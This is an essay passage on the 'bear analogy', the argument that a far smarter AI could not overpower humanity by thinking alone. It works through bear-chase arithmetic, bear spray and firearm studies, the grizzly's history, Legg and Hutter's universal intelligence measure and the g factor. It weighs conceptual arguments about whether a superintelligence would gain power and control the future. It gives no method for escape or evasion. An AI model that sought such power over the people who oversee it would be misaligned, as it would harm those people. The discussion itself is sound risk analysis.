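# Outrunning a bear: what intelligence measures and whether it gives power over the physical world

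## What the bear analogy claims, and one encounter worked through

The bear analogy is an informal argument about how much power artificial intelligence (AI) could gain over people. A clever person cannot outrun a bear, and people who use the analogy argue that a machine far cleverer than any human likewise could not overpower humanity just by thinking, because thinking alone does not move anything. The analogy has no known author. It is a reply to the claim that AI systems far more intelligent than people would, on average, gain power and resources more easily than people do, and so would gradually come to control the future. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI threatens human survival, sets out this claim.

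Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though researchers disagree about its exact definition. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in virtually all domains. The *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it more simply as a mind much more intelligent than any human. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) urges people not to build either, and writes that new AI systems are beginning to match and exceed humans across many cognitive domains. The bear analogy is mainly a reply to worries about superintelligence, and if the analogy is sound, many of those worries are misplaced.

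Some similar analogies are better documented. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk in Zagreb, the developer Maciej Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was then still alive and almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a cat carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour in his head, or even give up physics and devote his career to studying what motivates cats, but the cat would stay out if it did not want to go in. Cegłowski expects the objection that this is cheating because Hawking was disabled. He answers that an AI would start in much the same position, on a server with no body, and would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. He then gives the same task to Einstein, whom he describes as burly. Einstein could use his body, but physics would not help him in a contest of brute force, and the cat could do pretty well.

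Global Nerdy's *Maciej Ceglowski’s reassuring arguments* repeated the example of Hawking and the cat the day after OpenAI's leaders published a post on governing superintelligence, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* used it again in June 2026. But Hawking didn't need to persuade the cat, because he could ask someone else to pick it up. Cegłowski partly recognizes this, and adds that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, a machine might be no more able to think like a human than humans are to think like a cat. That is possible, but people have trained today's AI systems on an enormous quantity of human writing, and nobody has ever had anything equivalent from a cat.

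The other related claim is that intelligence is no match for a gun. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, complains in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* that people say this "as if guns had grown on trees". He imagines how a sceptical observer might have judged early humans five million years ago. They had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree. They would need steel to cut stone, but there was no steel lying about, and their bodies could not produce anything like the heat that melts metal. Every step towards a gun would have looked absurd to the observer. Yudkowsky then asks why anyone should be sure that an AI can do nothing interesting over the internet until a programmer builds it a robot body.

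The two sides of this exchange don't really answer each other, because they are talking about different timescales. People who say that intelligence is no match for a gun are thinking of one brilliant person facing one gunman for perhaps ten seconds, while Yudkowsky is thinking of a species over five million years. Each side is right on its own timescale, and most of the trouble with the bear analogy comes from a similar shift between timescales.

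### Three claims packed into one

Anyone who says that a clever person can't outrun a bear, and means it as a remark about AI, is making three claims:

1. A mind needs some means of acting.
2. Within a given encounter, thinking does not raise a physical limit.
3. Therefore a large advantage in intelligence does not bring dominance.

To judge these claims, we need to distinguish four terms. *Intelligence* here means how well an agent learns, predicts and plans, leaving aside its body, tools and position. *Physical capability* is the speed, strength, reach and endurance of its body or machines. *Resources* are whatever it can draw on besides its thinking, such as tools, money, materials, allies and time. *Power* is its ability to bring about what it wants in the real world, including against opposition.

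Suppose a hiker meets a bear on a gravel road. The hiker has more intelligence, and the bear has more physical capability. The hiker wants to get home alive, and whether that happens is a question about power. The analogy compares intelligence with physical capability and draws a conclusion about power. It also tacitly assumes that the hiker has almost no resources: no companion, no pepper spray and no warning.

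Some writers object to the word "intelligence" itself. Cegłowski, in the Idle Words talk, complains that different speakers use it to mean reasoning, skill at designing AI, a grasp of human behaviour, proficiency with language or correct prediction. Persuasion's *The misguided panic about superintelligence* goes further and denies that anyone can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between machines and humans. If so, this undermines both the phrase "much smarter than people" and the bear analogy, which accepts that the machine is more intelligent but says this won't help it. The difficulty hardly arises for a hiker and a bear, because it is clear without any scale of intelligence that only the hiker can read a trail map.

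The first claim is easy to accept, because even a very good mind cannot change the world if nothing in the world responds to it. Yudkowsky does not deny this. The early humans he describes were weak, but they had fingers. A machine's means of acting can be a person who reads its output and does as it suggests. The second claim can be expressed in numbers.

### Six seconds

A University of Alaska's *Bear Safety* (2009) leaflet puts the top speed of bears at 35 miles per hour, which is 56 km/h or about 15.6 metres per second. Suppose the hiker sprints at 25 km/h, a decent pace for someone who does not race, or about 6.9 metres per second. The hiker has a start of 50 metres and both run in a straight line at constant speed. The time to the catch is the head start divided by the difference in speeds:

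t = d / (v_bear − v_runner) = 50 / (15.6 − 6.9) ≈ 5.8 seconds

The hiker has covered about 40 metres.

If the hiker were Usain Bolt, the bear would still catch him. Outdoor Guide's *Here's How Fast Bears Can Run* gives his peak speed as 27.8 mph, or 44.7 km/h, so the bear would gain only 3.1 metres every second and take about 16 seconds to reach him. The real time would be shorter, because this assumes Bolt runs at peak speed from the first step and holds it for some 200 metres. Popular Science's *The Physics Of Usain Bolt’s Record-Breaking Sprint* gives his 2009 world record as 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. A bear that started 50 metres behind him at full speed would have been one metre back and still gaining when he crossed the line.

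How solid is the figure of 56 km/h? Less solid than its frequent repetition suggests. Kearns (1937), in *The Speed of Grizzly Bears*, went looking for evidence in Yellowstone, where he was assistant park naturalist, and found a handful of incidents in which staff had read the speed off a car. In 1930 two naturalists followed a mother and two cubs down a road walled in by snow for about two miles at 25 mph. Another mother, just out of hibernation, chased a ranger's car for about two miles through mud and slush at up to 28 mph. Four grizzlies on an oiled road averaged 30 mph for a quarter of a mile, and nobody was pressing them. Kearns had also heard reports of 35 mph but left them out, because he could not get a written statement for any of them. At the other end, Outdoor Life's *How Fast Can a Bear Run?* gives grizzlies 40 mph. The choice makes this much difference to the time of the catch:

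| Bear's speed | Runner at 25 km/h | Runner at Bolt's peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mph (48 km/h), the best that Kearns could verify | 7.7 s | 51 s |
| 35 mph (56 km/h), University of Alaska | 5.8 s | 16 s |
| 40 mph (64 km/h), Outdoor Life | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

Only the Bolt column changes much, and its 51-second figure is unrealistic because no sprinter can hold peak speed for nearly that long. The Yellowstone bears kept up 25 to 28 mph for two miles.

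The formula has no term for the runner's intelligence, so the answer would still be 5.8 seconds if the hiker had Einstein's brain. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues more generally that many problems have no vastly more efficient solution, so failing to find one is no sign of stupidity. Outrunning a bear on foot is a fair example, so the second claim holds.

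The analogy holds for a race, but the hiker does not have to race. The Interagency Grizzly Bear Committee warns that running will probably set off a chase, and that a bear can outrun the fastest human in any direction, including uphill. The University of Alaska leaflet tells people to stay calm, talk to the bear in a normal voice and wave their arms so that it can tell they are human. It says they may back away slowly on a diagonal, but should stop and hold their ground if the bear follows. The National Park Service's *Bear Attacks* says that bluff charges, in which a bear bounds forward to intimidate and then stops short or veers off, are more common than aggressive ones. Knowing all this doesn't make the hiker any faster, but it improves their chances by making speed matter less.

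### A minute, and then a day

Intelligence is little help in the six-second encounter, mostly because there is too little time to use it. An online newsletter, The Fight to Spread Life's *Hunting Superintelligence*, collects cases in which simpler animals kill cleverer ones. The larvae of *Epomis* beetles, with at most a million neurons by its estimate, ambush and eat frogs, which have around 15 million. Crocodiles take mammals at the water's edge, and spiders catch birds. These cases support the newsletter's conclusion that a short, disabling attack at a chokepoint removes the advantage of intelligence, and that time restores it. It also draws hope from them for humans who might one day face a superintelligence. That argument is weaker, because an ambush works only on prey that comes to the chokepoint, and an animal that understands the trap and has time to choose its path can avoid it.

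With a minute to prepare, the hiker can close up with companions and take a can of bear spray off a belt. The spray is a red pepper extract that makes a bear cough, struggle for breath and go temporarily blind. *Efficacy of Bear Deterrent Spray in Alaska* (Smith, Herrero and colleagues, 2008) covers 83 incidents from 1985 to 2006, drawn from agency files, newspapers and anecdote. In 72 of them somebody had sprayed a bear in self-defence. The spray stopped whatever the bear was doing in 46 of 50 cases with brown bears (the species that includes the grizzly), 18 of 20 with black bears and both cases with polar bears. Of the 175 people involved, three were injured, none badly enough to need a hospital. The average distance at the moment of spraying was four metres, which a bear at 56 km/h covers in about a quarter of a second. The researchers also measured the spray leaving the nozzle at more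 than 112 km/h, which is twice the bear's speed and faster than the hiker can run.

Bear spray succeeded in 92 per cent of brown bear incidents, but most of these bears were not attacking anyone. In 31 of the 50 incidents the animal was curious or looking for food or rubbish, and a bear that gave up on the rubbish counted as a success. In 18 the bear was aggressive. The distance was known for 14 of those, and spray stopped the bear in 12. In one of the other two, the bear ran through the cloud and halted a metre from the person. People doing bear management account for 30 per cent of all the incidents, and Tom Smith, the lead author, told Outside magazine for its article *Does Bear Spray Work?* that these were largely deliberate hazings, not surprise encounters. The sample also leaves out everyone who never got the can out in time. In an earlier study that Smith and colleagues summarise,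 Herrero and Higgins credited spray with ending the unwanted behaviour in 15 of 16 aggressive encounters with brown bears, yet in six cases the bear went on acting aggressively and in three it attacked the person with the can.

Outside overcorrects, though, by reporting that spray stopped only three of nine charges by brown bears, or 33 per cent. Its writer says that Smith, when asked, agreed the data led to that figure. But by the paper's own counts, nine of those 14 aggressive bears charged before anyone sprayed them, and only two of the 14 kept coming. Spray must therefore have stopped at least seven of the nine charges, though the sample is tiny.

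In seven incidents in the spray study, people had sprayed bear spray on their belongings, or around a tent or a river bank, as though it were insect repellent. Dried residue attracts brown bears, and they came and wrecked the property. The spray was the same as in cans used properly, so the different result came from what the owner knew.

With a day to prepare, the hiker can do better than carry a can. They can store food where a bear won't find it and choose a route that avoids thick brush, since Outside reports from Smith's later work that bears are more likely to engage with people where visibility is poor. With a little foresight, they can also bring friends, who are a resource like the can. Smith told the magazine that, to the best of his knowledge, he had never seen a case in which a bear made contact with two or more people who stayed grouped together.

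A day is also long enough to borrow a rifle, though perhaps not to learn to use it well. *Efficacy of firearms for bear deterrence in Alaska* (2012), another study led by Smith, covers 269 incidents between 1883 and 2009, involving 444 people and at least 367 bears. Handguns stopped the bear's aggression in 84 per cent of cases and long guns in 76 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bears died in 61 per cent of the incidents. In close encounters, people with firearms were injured at the same rate whether or not they used them. Many people cannot load or aim quickly enough in the panic of an attack, the Associated Press (2012) reported from the study. The type of gun and the number of shots did not help predict how an incident would end. The useful predictors were the species and kind of bear, what the person was doing, whether the bear charged and whether fish or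 game meat was present.

This sample is biased in the opposite direction from the spray sample. Newspapers cover maulings, so the study probably missed few cases in which somebody got hurt. But it lacked Alaska's records of bears killed in defence of life or property, cases in which the shooter was usually unhurt. Smith told Outside that the older records were missing from the files and that the state had refused him the newer ones on privacy grounds. The paper acknowledges that including them would have raised the success rate. Using an analysis of those records for 1986 to 1996, Outside's writer counts 218 charges by brown bears, eight human injuries and two deaths, so at least 95 per cent of the charges left nobody hurt. That figure is biased upwards, because people file these reports after killing a bear.

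So the two studies can't settle whether spray works better than a gun, and Smith says he never meant anyone to compare them. Neither study includes people who carried nothing, so we don't know how many of these bears would have turned away anyway, though it may be quite a few because bluffs are so common. The studies do support the more modest claim that people who are far slower and weaker than a bear mostly come through close encounters, even with aggressive bears, if they have a tool and some idea of how to use it.

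### A century

If the preparation lasts a century or two, a whole population does it rather than a single hiker. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service uses an estimate of about 50,000 grizzlies in the western part of what is now the contiguous United States around 1800. Settlers, ranchers and government hunters shot, trapped and poisoned them, and farms and pasture took over much of their range. By 1975 fewer than a thousand were left. That year the federal government listed the grizzly as threatened under the Endangered Species Act, which made it illegal to kill one in most circumstances. Numbers have since climbed to around 2,000, most of them in and around Yellowstone and Glacier national parks.

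The bears were as fast in 1975 as in 1800, and anyone who tried to outrun one in any year between would have lost, for the reason in the formula. The first two claims were therefore true throughout that period, yet humans took most of the bears' territory during it. Whatever the cause, this shows that the third claim does not follow from the first two. Those claims concern what a mind can do in one encounter with what it has to hand, while dominance depends on who decides which encounters take place and with what equipment.

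The grizzlies' recovery shows this more clearly than their slaughter did. Grizzlies came back because people stopped wanting them dead and protected them by law, not because the bears were strong. Within wide limits, people now decide how many bears live in Montana. That is power in the sense given above, which a sprint between a person and a bear doesn't measure.

In *Science AMA series* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written at length on superintelligence, describes a different bear, which tries to imagine a "superbear" based on what it knows about bears. It would presumably imagine longer claws, but it would not think of pepper spray, let alone the Endangered Species Act. Bostrom suggests that people who try to picture a superintelligence may be making the same mistake. This is a reason to distrust confident statements about what such a machine could never do, but it isn't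 evidence of what one could do.

People's defeat of the grizzlies does not show that a cleverer machine would defeat people, either. The settlers were cleverer than the bears, but there were also millions of them against some tens of thousands of grizzlies, and they carried rifles, steel traps and strychnine that they had not invented and mostly could not have made. Each generation inherited its tools and know-how from the one before. Because the settlers had numbers and inherited resources as well as intelligence, we cannot tell from this history what intelligence would have done alone.

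Comparing California with Alaska helps a little to separate the effect of intelligence from that of other factors. California has had no wild grizzlies for about a century. Alaska's bear populations are healthy and productive, according to the Alaska Department of Fish & Game's *Brown Bear* page, with as many as one bear per square mile where food is abundant, as on Kodiak Island. The gap in intelligence between people and bears is the same in both states, but the outcomes are opposite. The states differ in how many people moved in, what they wanted the land for and what the law allowed. This fits the claim in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that communities with greater collective intelligence generally get their way when they also have opportunities in the physical world to use it.

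That condition matters a great deal. A rancher who shot a grizzly in 1880 probably couldn't have outwitted one barehanded, and he didn't need to. Other people had worked out the metallurgy and the chemistry, and a shop had sold him the cartridges. Without the rifle, his neighbours and his horse, he would have had only his brain and a 50-metre head start on foot.

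## Intelligence defined as success at goals

Defining intelligence as success quickly settles the argument about the bear. People who write about the risks of AI often do something close to this, and their usual wording comes from *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter (2007) based that paper's definition on what a number of experts' definitions of human intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

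They wanted a measure that would work for a dog, a fly or a chatbot as well as for a person. An IQ score would not do, because it only compares someone with other people, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude. So they turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns its next action.
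- μ is an environment. It is a rule that takes the agent's actions and returns what the agent sees next, together with a reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the rewards so that V never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program halves it.
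- Σ is an instruction to do this for every environment that a computer could simulate, and to add up the results.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total. Legg and Hutter call it the agent's universal intelligence.

Their first example is a betting game. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, the player calls the number of heads before they land, and a correct call wins both coins. The player's way of choosing calls is π, and the coins, the tossing and the payout together are μ. With fair coins, the best policy is always to call one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player will notice after some rounds and change the call.

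Legg and Hutter weight the environments because there are infinitely many of them, so they can't all count equally. Simpler environments get more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on Legg and Hutter's measure, and they think this is what we mean by intelligent.

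### A puzzle, a market and a bear

A version of the sum with only three environments is enough to show what we can and can't learn from the total. The first environment is a puzzle, the second is a market, and in the third a bear chases the agent, which has a slow body. Their programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| Environment | Weight | Strong mind | Weak mind |
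|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Market | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chase by a bear | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.6625 | 0.2375 |

The strong mind's total is 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.0125 = 0.6625, and the weak mind's is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.0125 = 0.2375. On this measure the strong mind is nearly three times as intelligent, but the bear catches both. Even if the strong mind scored zero in the chase, its total would only fall to 0.65.

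A higher average score doesn't show that an agent will do better in a particular environment, unless that environment has a large weight. Real situations have tiny weights. An environment that takes a hundred bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−100), so an agent could fail in it completely and lose less than 10^(−30) of a point. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text, far too few to describe a gravel road with a bear on it, so that situation would have an even smaller weight.

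An agent with a very high total would have learned many regularities in simple environments, and Legg and Hutter expect it to do reasonably well in many complicated ones too. They don't claim that it succeeds everywhere, and they describe a game in which an intelligent player fails. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, but the questioner shoots a player who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the one most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

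Bill Hibbard gives a less violent case in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Hutter has described a theoretical agent, AIXI, that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and so gets the highest possible total. Hibbard would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. AIXI starts with no specific knowledge of Earth, while Google's self-driving system starts with a good deal, so Google's system would drive better here but do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

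### Where the legs belong

In the formula, the agent only chooses actions. Legg and Hutter give "left", "right", "up" and "down" as a sample set, and the agent sends one of these symbols. Whatever carries out the action belongs to the environment, μ. When a hiker decides to run, their stride length and blisters are part of the environment, as is the gravel. This convention is common in the field. A forum thread called *The definition of self* quotes the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which counts an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as part of the environment.

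Suppose the hiker gets a motorcycle, which either mind can ride. The hiker's policy stays the same, but the environment is now a chase on a motorcycle, which was already on the full list. If this environment has a weight of 1/16 and both minds score 0.9 in it, including it brings the strong mind's total to 0.71875 and the weak mind's to 0.29375, whether or not anyone owns a motorcycle. Getting the motorcycle raises the hiker's result in the actual world from 0.1 to 0.9, but it doesn't raise the hiker's intelligence, because the formula already covers the chase both with and without it.

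This is right if intelligence means the quality of an agent's thinking. But someone has to choose where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that researchers often describe the same learning problem differently, treating a data preparation step sometimes as part of the agent and sometimes as part of the environment. The values they calculate, which correspond to V in the formula, depend on this choice.

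The boundary between agent and environment is also cleaner in the formula than in reality. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, describes a set-up in which only sensations go into the agent and only actions come out, and notes that nothing in such a world can kill the agent or change how it thinks. A psychedelic mushroom can change how a real agent thinks, and an anvil on the head or a bear can do that or kill it. The formula can represent a mauling as a low reward and, with some adjustment, death as a world that stops sending signals, but it cannot represent a hiker who survives with a concussion and plans badly afterwards.

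A deeper objection is that some of the success we credit to minds is due to bodies. The philosopher Andy Clark (2008) discusses a two-legged robot with knees that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor or controller because of the shape and weight of its legs. He quotes a principle from robotics that a task is divided among an agent's shape, materials, control system and surroundings. If so, it may be hard to say how much of a good runner's skill is thinking. This hardly matters in a race against a bear, because the hiker would still need to run 8.7 metres per second faster.

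People who use Legg and Hutter's sentence without the formula tend to lose the distinction. They take "ability to achieve goals" to describe the whole hiker, legs included. An online post, *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, objects to this reading. An agent that loses its legs but can still think as well as before can achieve far fewer goals in many environments, but the post argues that it is no less intelligent. The post proposes the word "competence" for what Legg and Hutter's sentence describes. Competence depends on an agent's intelligence, sensors, means of acting, processing speed and memory, and the post proposes studying these separately to see what happens when one changes and the rest stay the same.

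The post also describes the opposite case, an agent whose controls reach every part of its environment directly. It could put the world into any state it wanted without looking first, so it would be perfectly competent and would hardly need to think. The post makes a similar point about companies, which some people offer as existing examples of superintelligence. Companies can do many things that individuals can't, but they act on the world through very different means, and we would need to allow for that before attributing the difference to intelligence.

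These points are a good objection to the sentence but a poor one to the formula, because in the formula an agent that loses its legs has moved to another environment and keeps its score. The post and the formula do differ on what counts as thinking. The author distinguishes fixed responses, as in a lookup table, from models that work out a response, and both of these from the process that builds and corrects the models. The author calls only this last process intelligence. Legg and Hutter say they don't care what goes on inside an agent, so they would give full credit to an absurdly large lookup table if it did well enough across enough environments.

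### Stalin's other lives

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who often covers AI on his podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He attributes such people's power mostly to authority and trust.

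An obvious reply is that the definition covers "a wide range" of environments, and Stalin's career was only one case. In the formula, his office, his party and his secret police belong to the environment, as the hiker's legs do. To rank him, we would have to ask how he would have done from many starting positions, such as a clerk in Zurich or a junior officer in a stable country. Suppose a dictator scores 0.9 from the top of a state and 0.2 from each of nine humbler positions, while an obscure engineer scores 0.5 from all ten. With equal weights, the dictator averages 0.27 and the engineer 0.5. The engineer is more intelligent by this definition, though the dictator is more powerful while he is at the top of a state.

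That accounts for the office Stalin held, but not for everything else that affected his success. He was a cobbler's son from a small town in Georgia, so his rise is some evidence of ability, but we can't rerun history to see how often he would have risen. Even if we could change his starting position, we would be comparing more than his thinking. A reader replying on Patel's blog lists charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk as traits that matter alongside intelligence, and Stalin would still have had all of them in Zurich.

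Charisma is partly a matter of voice and face, and the formula counts that part as environment. The formula leaves out desire for power, because the rewards fix what the agent is trying to get. But tolerance of risk affects which actions a person chooses, so it is part of π, and where boldness earns more reward it will count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence. Their answer to critics who ask about emotion or creativity is that such things matter to the extent that they measurably affect performance. Someone who thinks boldness and intelligence are different things will find the measure too broad, even after it has averaged over every starting position.

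The ranking also depends on which starting positions are included. Stalin may come out near the top after all if most of them are committee meetings in one-party states, but he probably won't if most are coin games and puzzles.

### Who chooses the weights?

Legg and Hutter have an exact answer to this, since K fixes the weight of every environment. But no program can compute K in general. To be sure you had found the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of these run forever, and there is no general method for telling which. Legg and Hutter say they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They suggest approximating an agent's score by testing the agent on a sample of randomly generated environments, or by replacing K with a computable measure that also takes running time into account.

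The second, worse fault is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so somebody has to pick a reference machine. For many purposes the choice is harmless. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to K. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so a 20-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

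When tasks with shorter descriptions get more weight, the choice of machine used to describe them can reverse a ranking. Suppose a generalist scores 0.9 at a puzzle and 0.2 at chess, while a chess program scores 0.1 at the puzzle and 1.0 at chess. On machine A, the puzzle takes one bit to describe and chess takes ten. Machine B has chess built in, so chess takes one bit and the puzzle takes ten. The generalist therefore ranks higher on machine A, and the chess program ranks higher on machine B.

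| | Generalist | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Total on machine A | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| Total on machine B | 0.101 | 0.500 |

Hutter later helped show how much this score depends on the choice of reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) take any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow and construct a reference machine to favour it. The machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent breaks it, a state they call hell. By making that weight large enough, they can bring the rule's score as close as they like to the maximum, even if the rule is "do nothing". If AIXI uses such a machine, it follows the rule to avoid hell, and if the rule is a bad one, AIXI scores close to the minimum when graded on the original machine. Leike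 and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence score is "entirely subjective".

They admit that their machines are highly unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be right, but nobody has managed to say which machines are natural. One could insist on a machine that needs only a short translation program on some standard computer, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard computer.

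Giving all possible problems equal weight doesn't help either, because according to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method would then do better on average than any other. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems don't affect their definition, because it weights problems unequally. But their whole ranking then depends on the preference for simple environments, and not everyone accepts the argument for that preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls their definition a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it.

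I wouldn't worry about this when comparing a hiker with a bear. It matters more for claims about people and machines, because Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would rank. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid scores of this kind. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that intelligence is whatever does two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and steering towards chosen outcomes. They compare it to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster wheel have little in common inside, but all are engines because of the work they do.

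Prediction is the easier half of intelligence to measure, but the scoring method matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has an 80 per cent chance, and their score is the probability they gave to what actually happened. An honest forecast of 80 per cent rain and 20 per cent dry scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be certain of rain scores 0.8 on average, so this method rewards exaggeration. If the score is the logarithm of the probability instead, an honest forecast does best on average, because a single failure after a claim of certainty loses infinitely many points. As minds with the same information get better at predicting, their forecasts therefore tend to converge. Their goals can still differ, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides of a war.

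The page can be read as including power in "steering" or as leaving it out. Yudkowsky and Soares retell Aesop's fable of the fox who can't leap high enough to reach some grapes and decides that they were probably sour. They say that the fox has let his inability to steer to the grapes affect his prediction of how they taste. But the fox lacks stronger legs. If this is a failure of steering, then steering is just power, and Usain Bolt steers away from bears better than the hiker does, as a general with ten divisions steers better than an equally skilled one with two.

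In a footnote, however, they imagine that the fox might later pay a rabbit who can jump high enough to fetch the grapes. The fox has the same legs as before but has made better use of what was available. They also remark that you can teach someone to drive wherever that person wants to go. Steering here means choosing well among the actions an agent has, which is close to what π does in the formula, and it doesn't include power. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence in a similar way, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that Legg and Hutter quote. It covers the fox's idea of hiring a rabbit but not the fox's legs.

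Prediction seems to depend less on physical ability than achieving goals does, because a forecaster doesn't need to be able to move. A commenter on the post about competence imagines a system that watches the world and forms very accurate beliefs about it, but can't change anything and doesn't want to. Most people would probably call such a system intelligent, though it achieves no goals unless we count accuracy as one. In the long run, however, prediction also needs equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares note that predicting the physical world can require experiments, and that someone halfway through building an apparatus may discover it needs stronger magnets. A mind that can't get the magnets will eventually predict worse than one that can, however well it thinks.

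### True by definition

If intelligence means success at getting what one wants, then "intelligence gives power" is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict what a particular machine will do. How intelligent something is also depends on which successes count. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

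A familiar argument about AI can switch between two meanings of "intelligence". The argument is that a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and that a superintelligence would therefore achieve its goals even where they conflict with ours. The conclusion follows if "ability" covers every means of getting one's way. But then nobody can know that a machine is superintelligent until they know how much it can get done against opposition, and proofs and computer programs are not enough to show that. If intelligence means the quality of the machine's thinking, proofs and programs are good evidence of it, but the conclusion needs the further premise that better thinking brings success in the actual world against opponents who may have more money, more soldiers and control of the power switch. People who use the second meaning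 to show that the machine is superintelligent, and the first to show that it would win, leave out this premise, even though it most needs defending.

The success definition would also make the bear analogy too easy to refute. The analogy concludes that a large advantage in intelligence does not bring dominance. If intelligence includes power, this claim contradicts itself, and no evidence about bears, rifles or bear spray is needed to refute it. Yet the people who make the claim clearly mean something by it, and they could be right.

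Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the circularity, but it leaves open whether an intelligent agent will succeed in a particular environment. They say that an agent with a very high Υ works well over a wide range of environments by definition. It could still do poorly in this environment, with the body and opponents it happens to have here. In the toy example, the strong mind's total was almost three times the weak mind's, yet it did no better against the bear. To find out whether intelligence gives power, someone has to measure how well an agent thinks without looking at who won, then compare that measurement with the results.

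## Intelligence measured by tests

Psychologists have measured how well people think for more than a century, using tests rather than worldly success such as wealth or victory in war. They give a large group a variety of short mental tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, shape puzzles and repeating digits backwards, and compare the scores. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that the scores correlate, so someone who does well on one test will probably do better than average on the rest, even where the tests seem to have little in common. He explained this by a single general factor, which he called g.

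No test measures g directly. Statisticians infer it from the correlations, using a model that in its simplest form has one line:

score on test j = λ_j × g + everything else that affects test j

Here λ_j (lambda) is the test's *loading*, meaning its correlation with g. If the tests share nothing except g, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and shape puzzles 0.6. The model predicts a correlation of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.42 between arithmetic and puzzles. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. These shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. With real tests, the average for people is usually 40 to 50 per cent, and narrower abilities and luck on the day account for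 the rest.

The g factor describes how people differ from one another. If everyone scored the same on every test, there would be no correlations and no g, though everyone could still think. g therefore depends on the group being tested, and a group of machines can lack it. Suppose a pocket calculator, a chess program and a translation program each score 1 on their own speciality and 0 on the other two. The correlation between any two tests is then −0.5. In people, health and schooling affect many abilities at once, but an engineer can build a machine that does only one task.

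### Better at everything at once

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, resemble people more than calculators in this respect. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 LLMs on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, according to Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026). Every test loaded heavily on a general factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", according to Ryan Kearns's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

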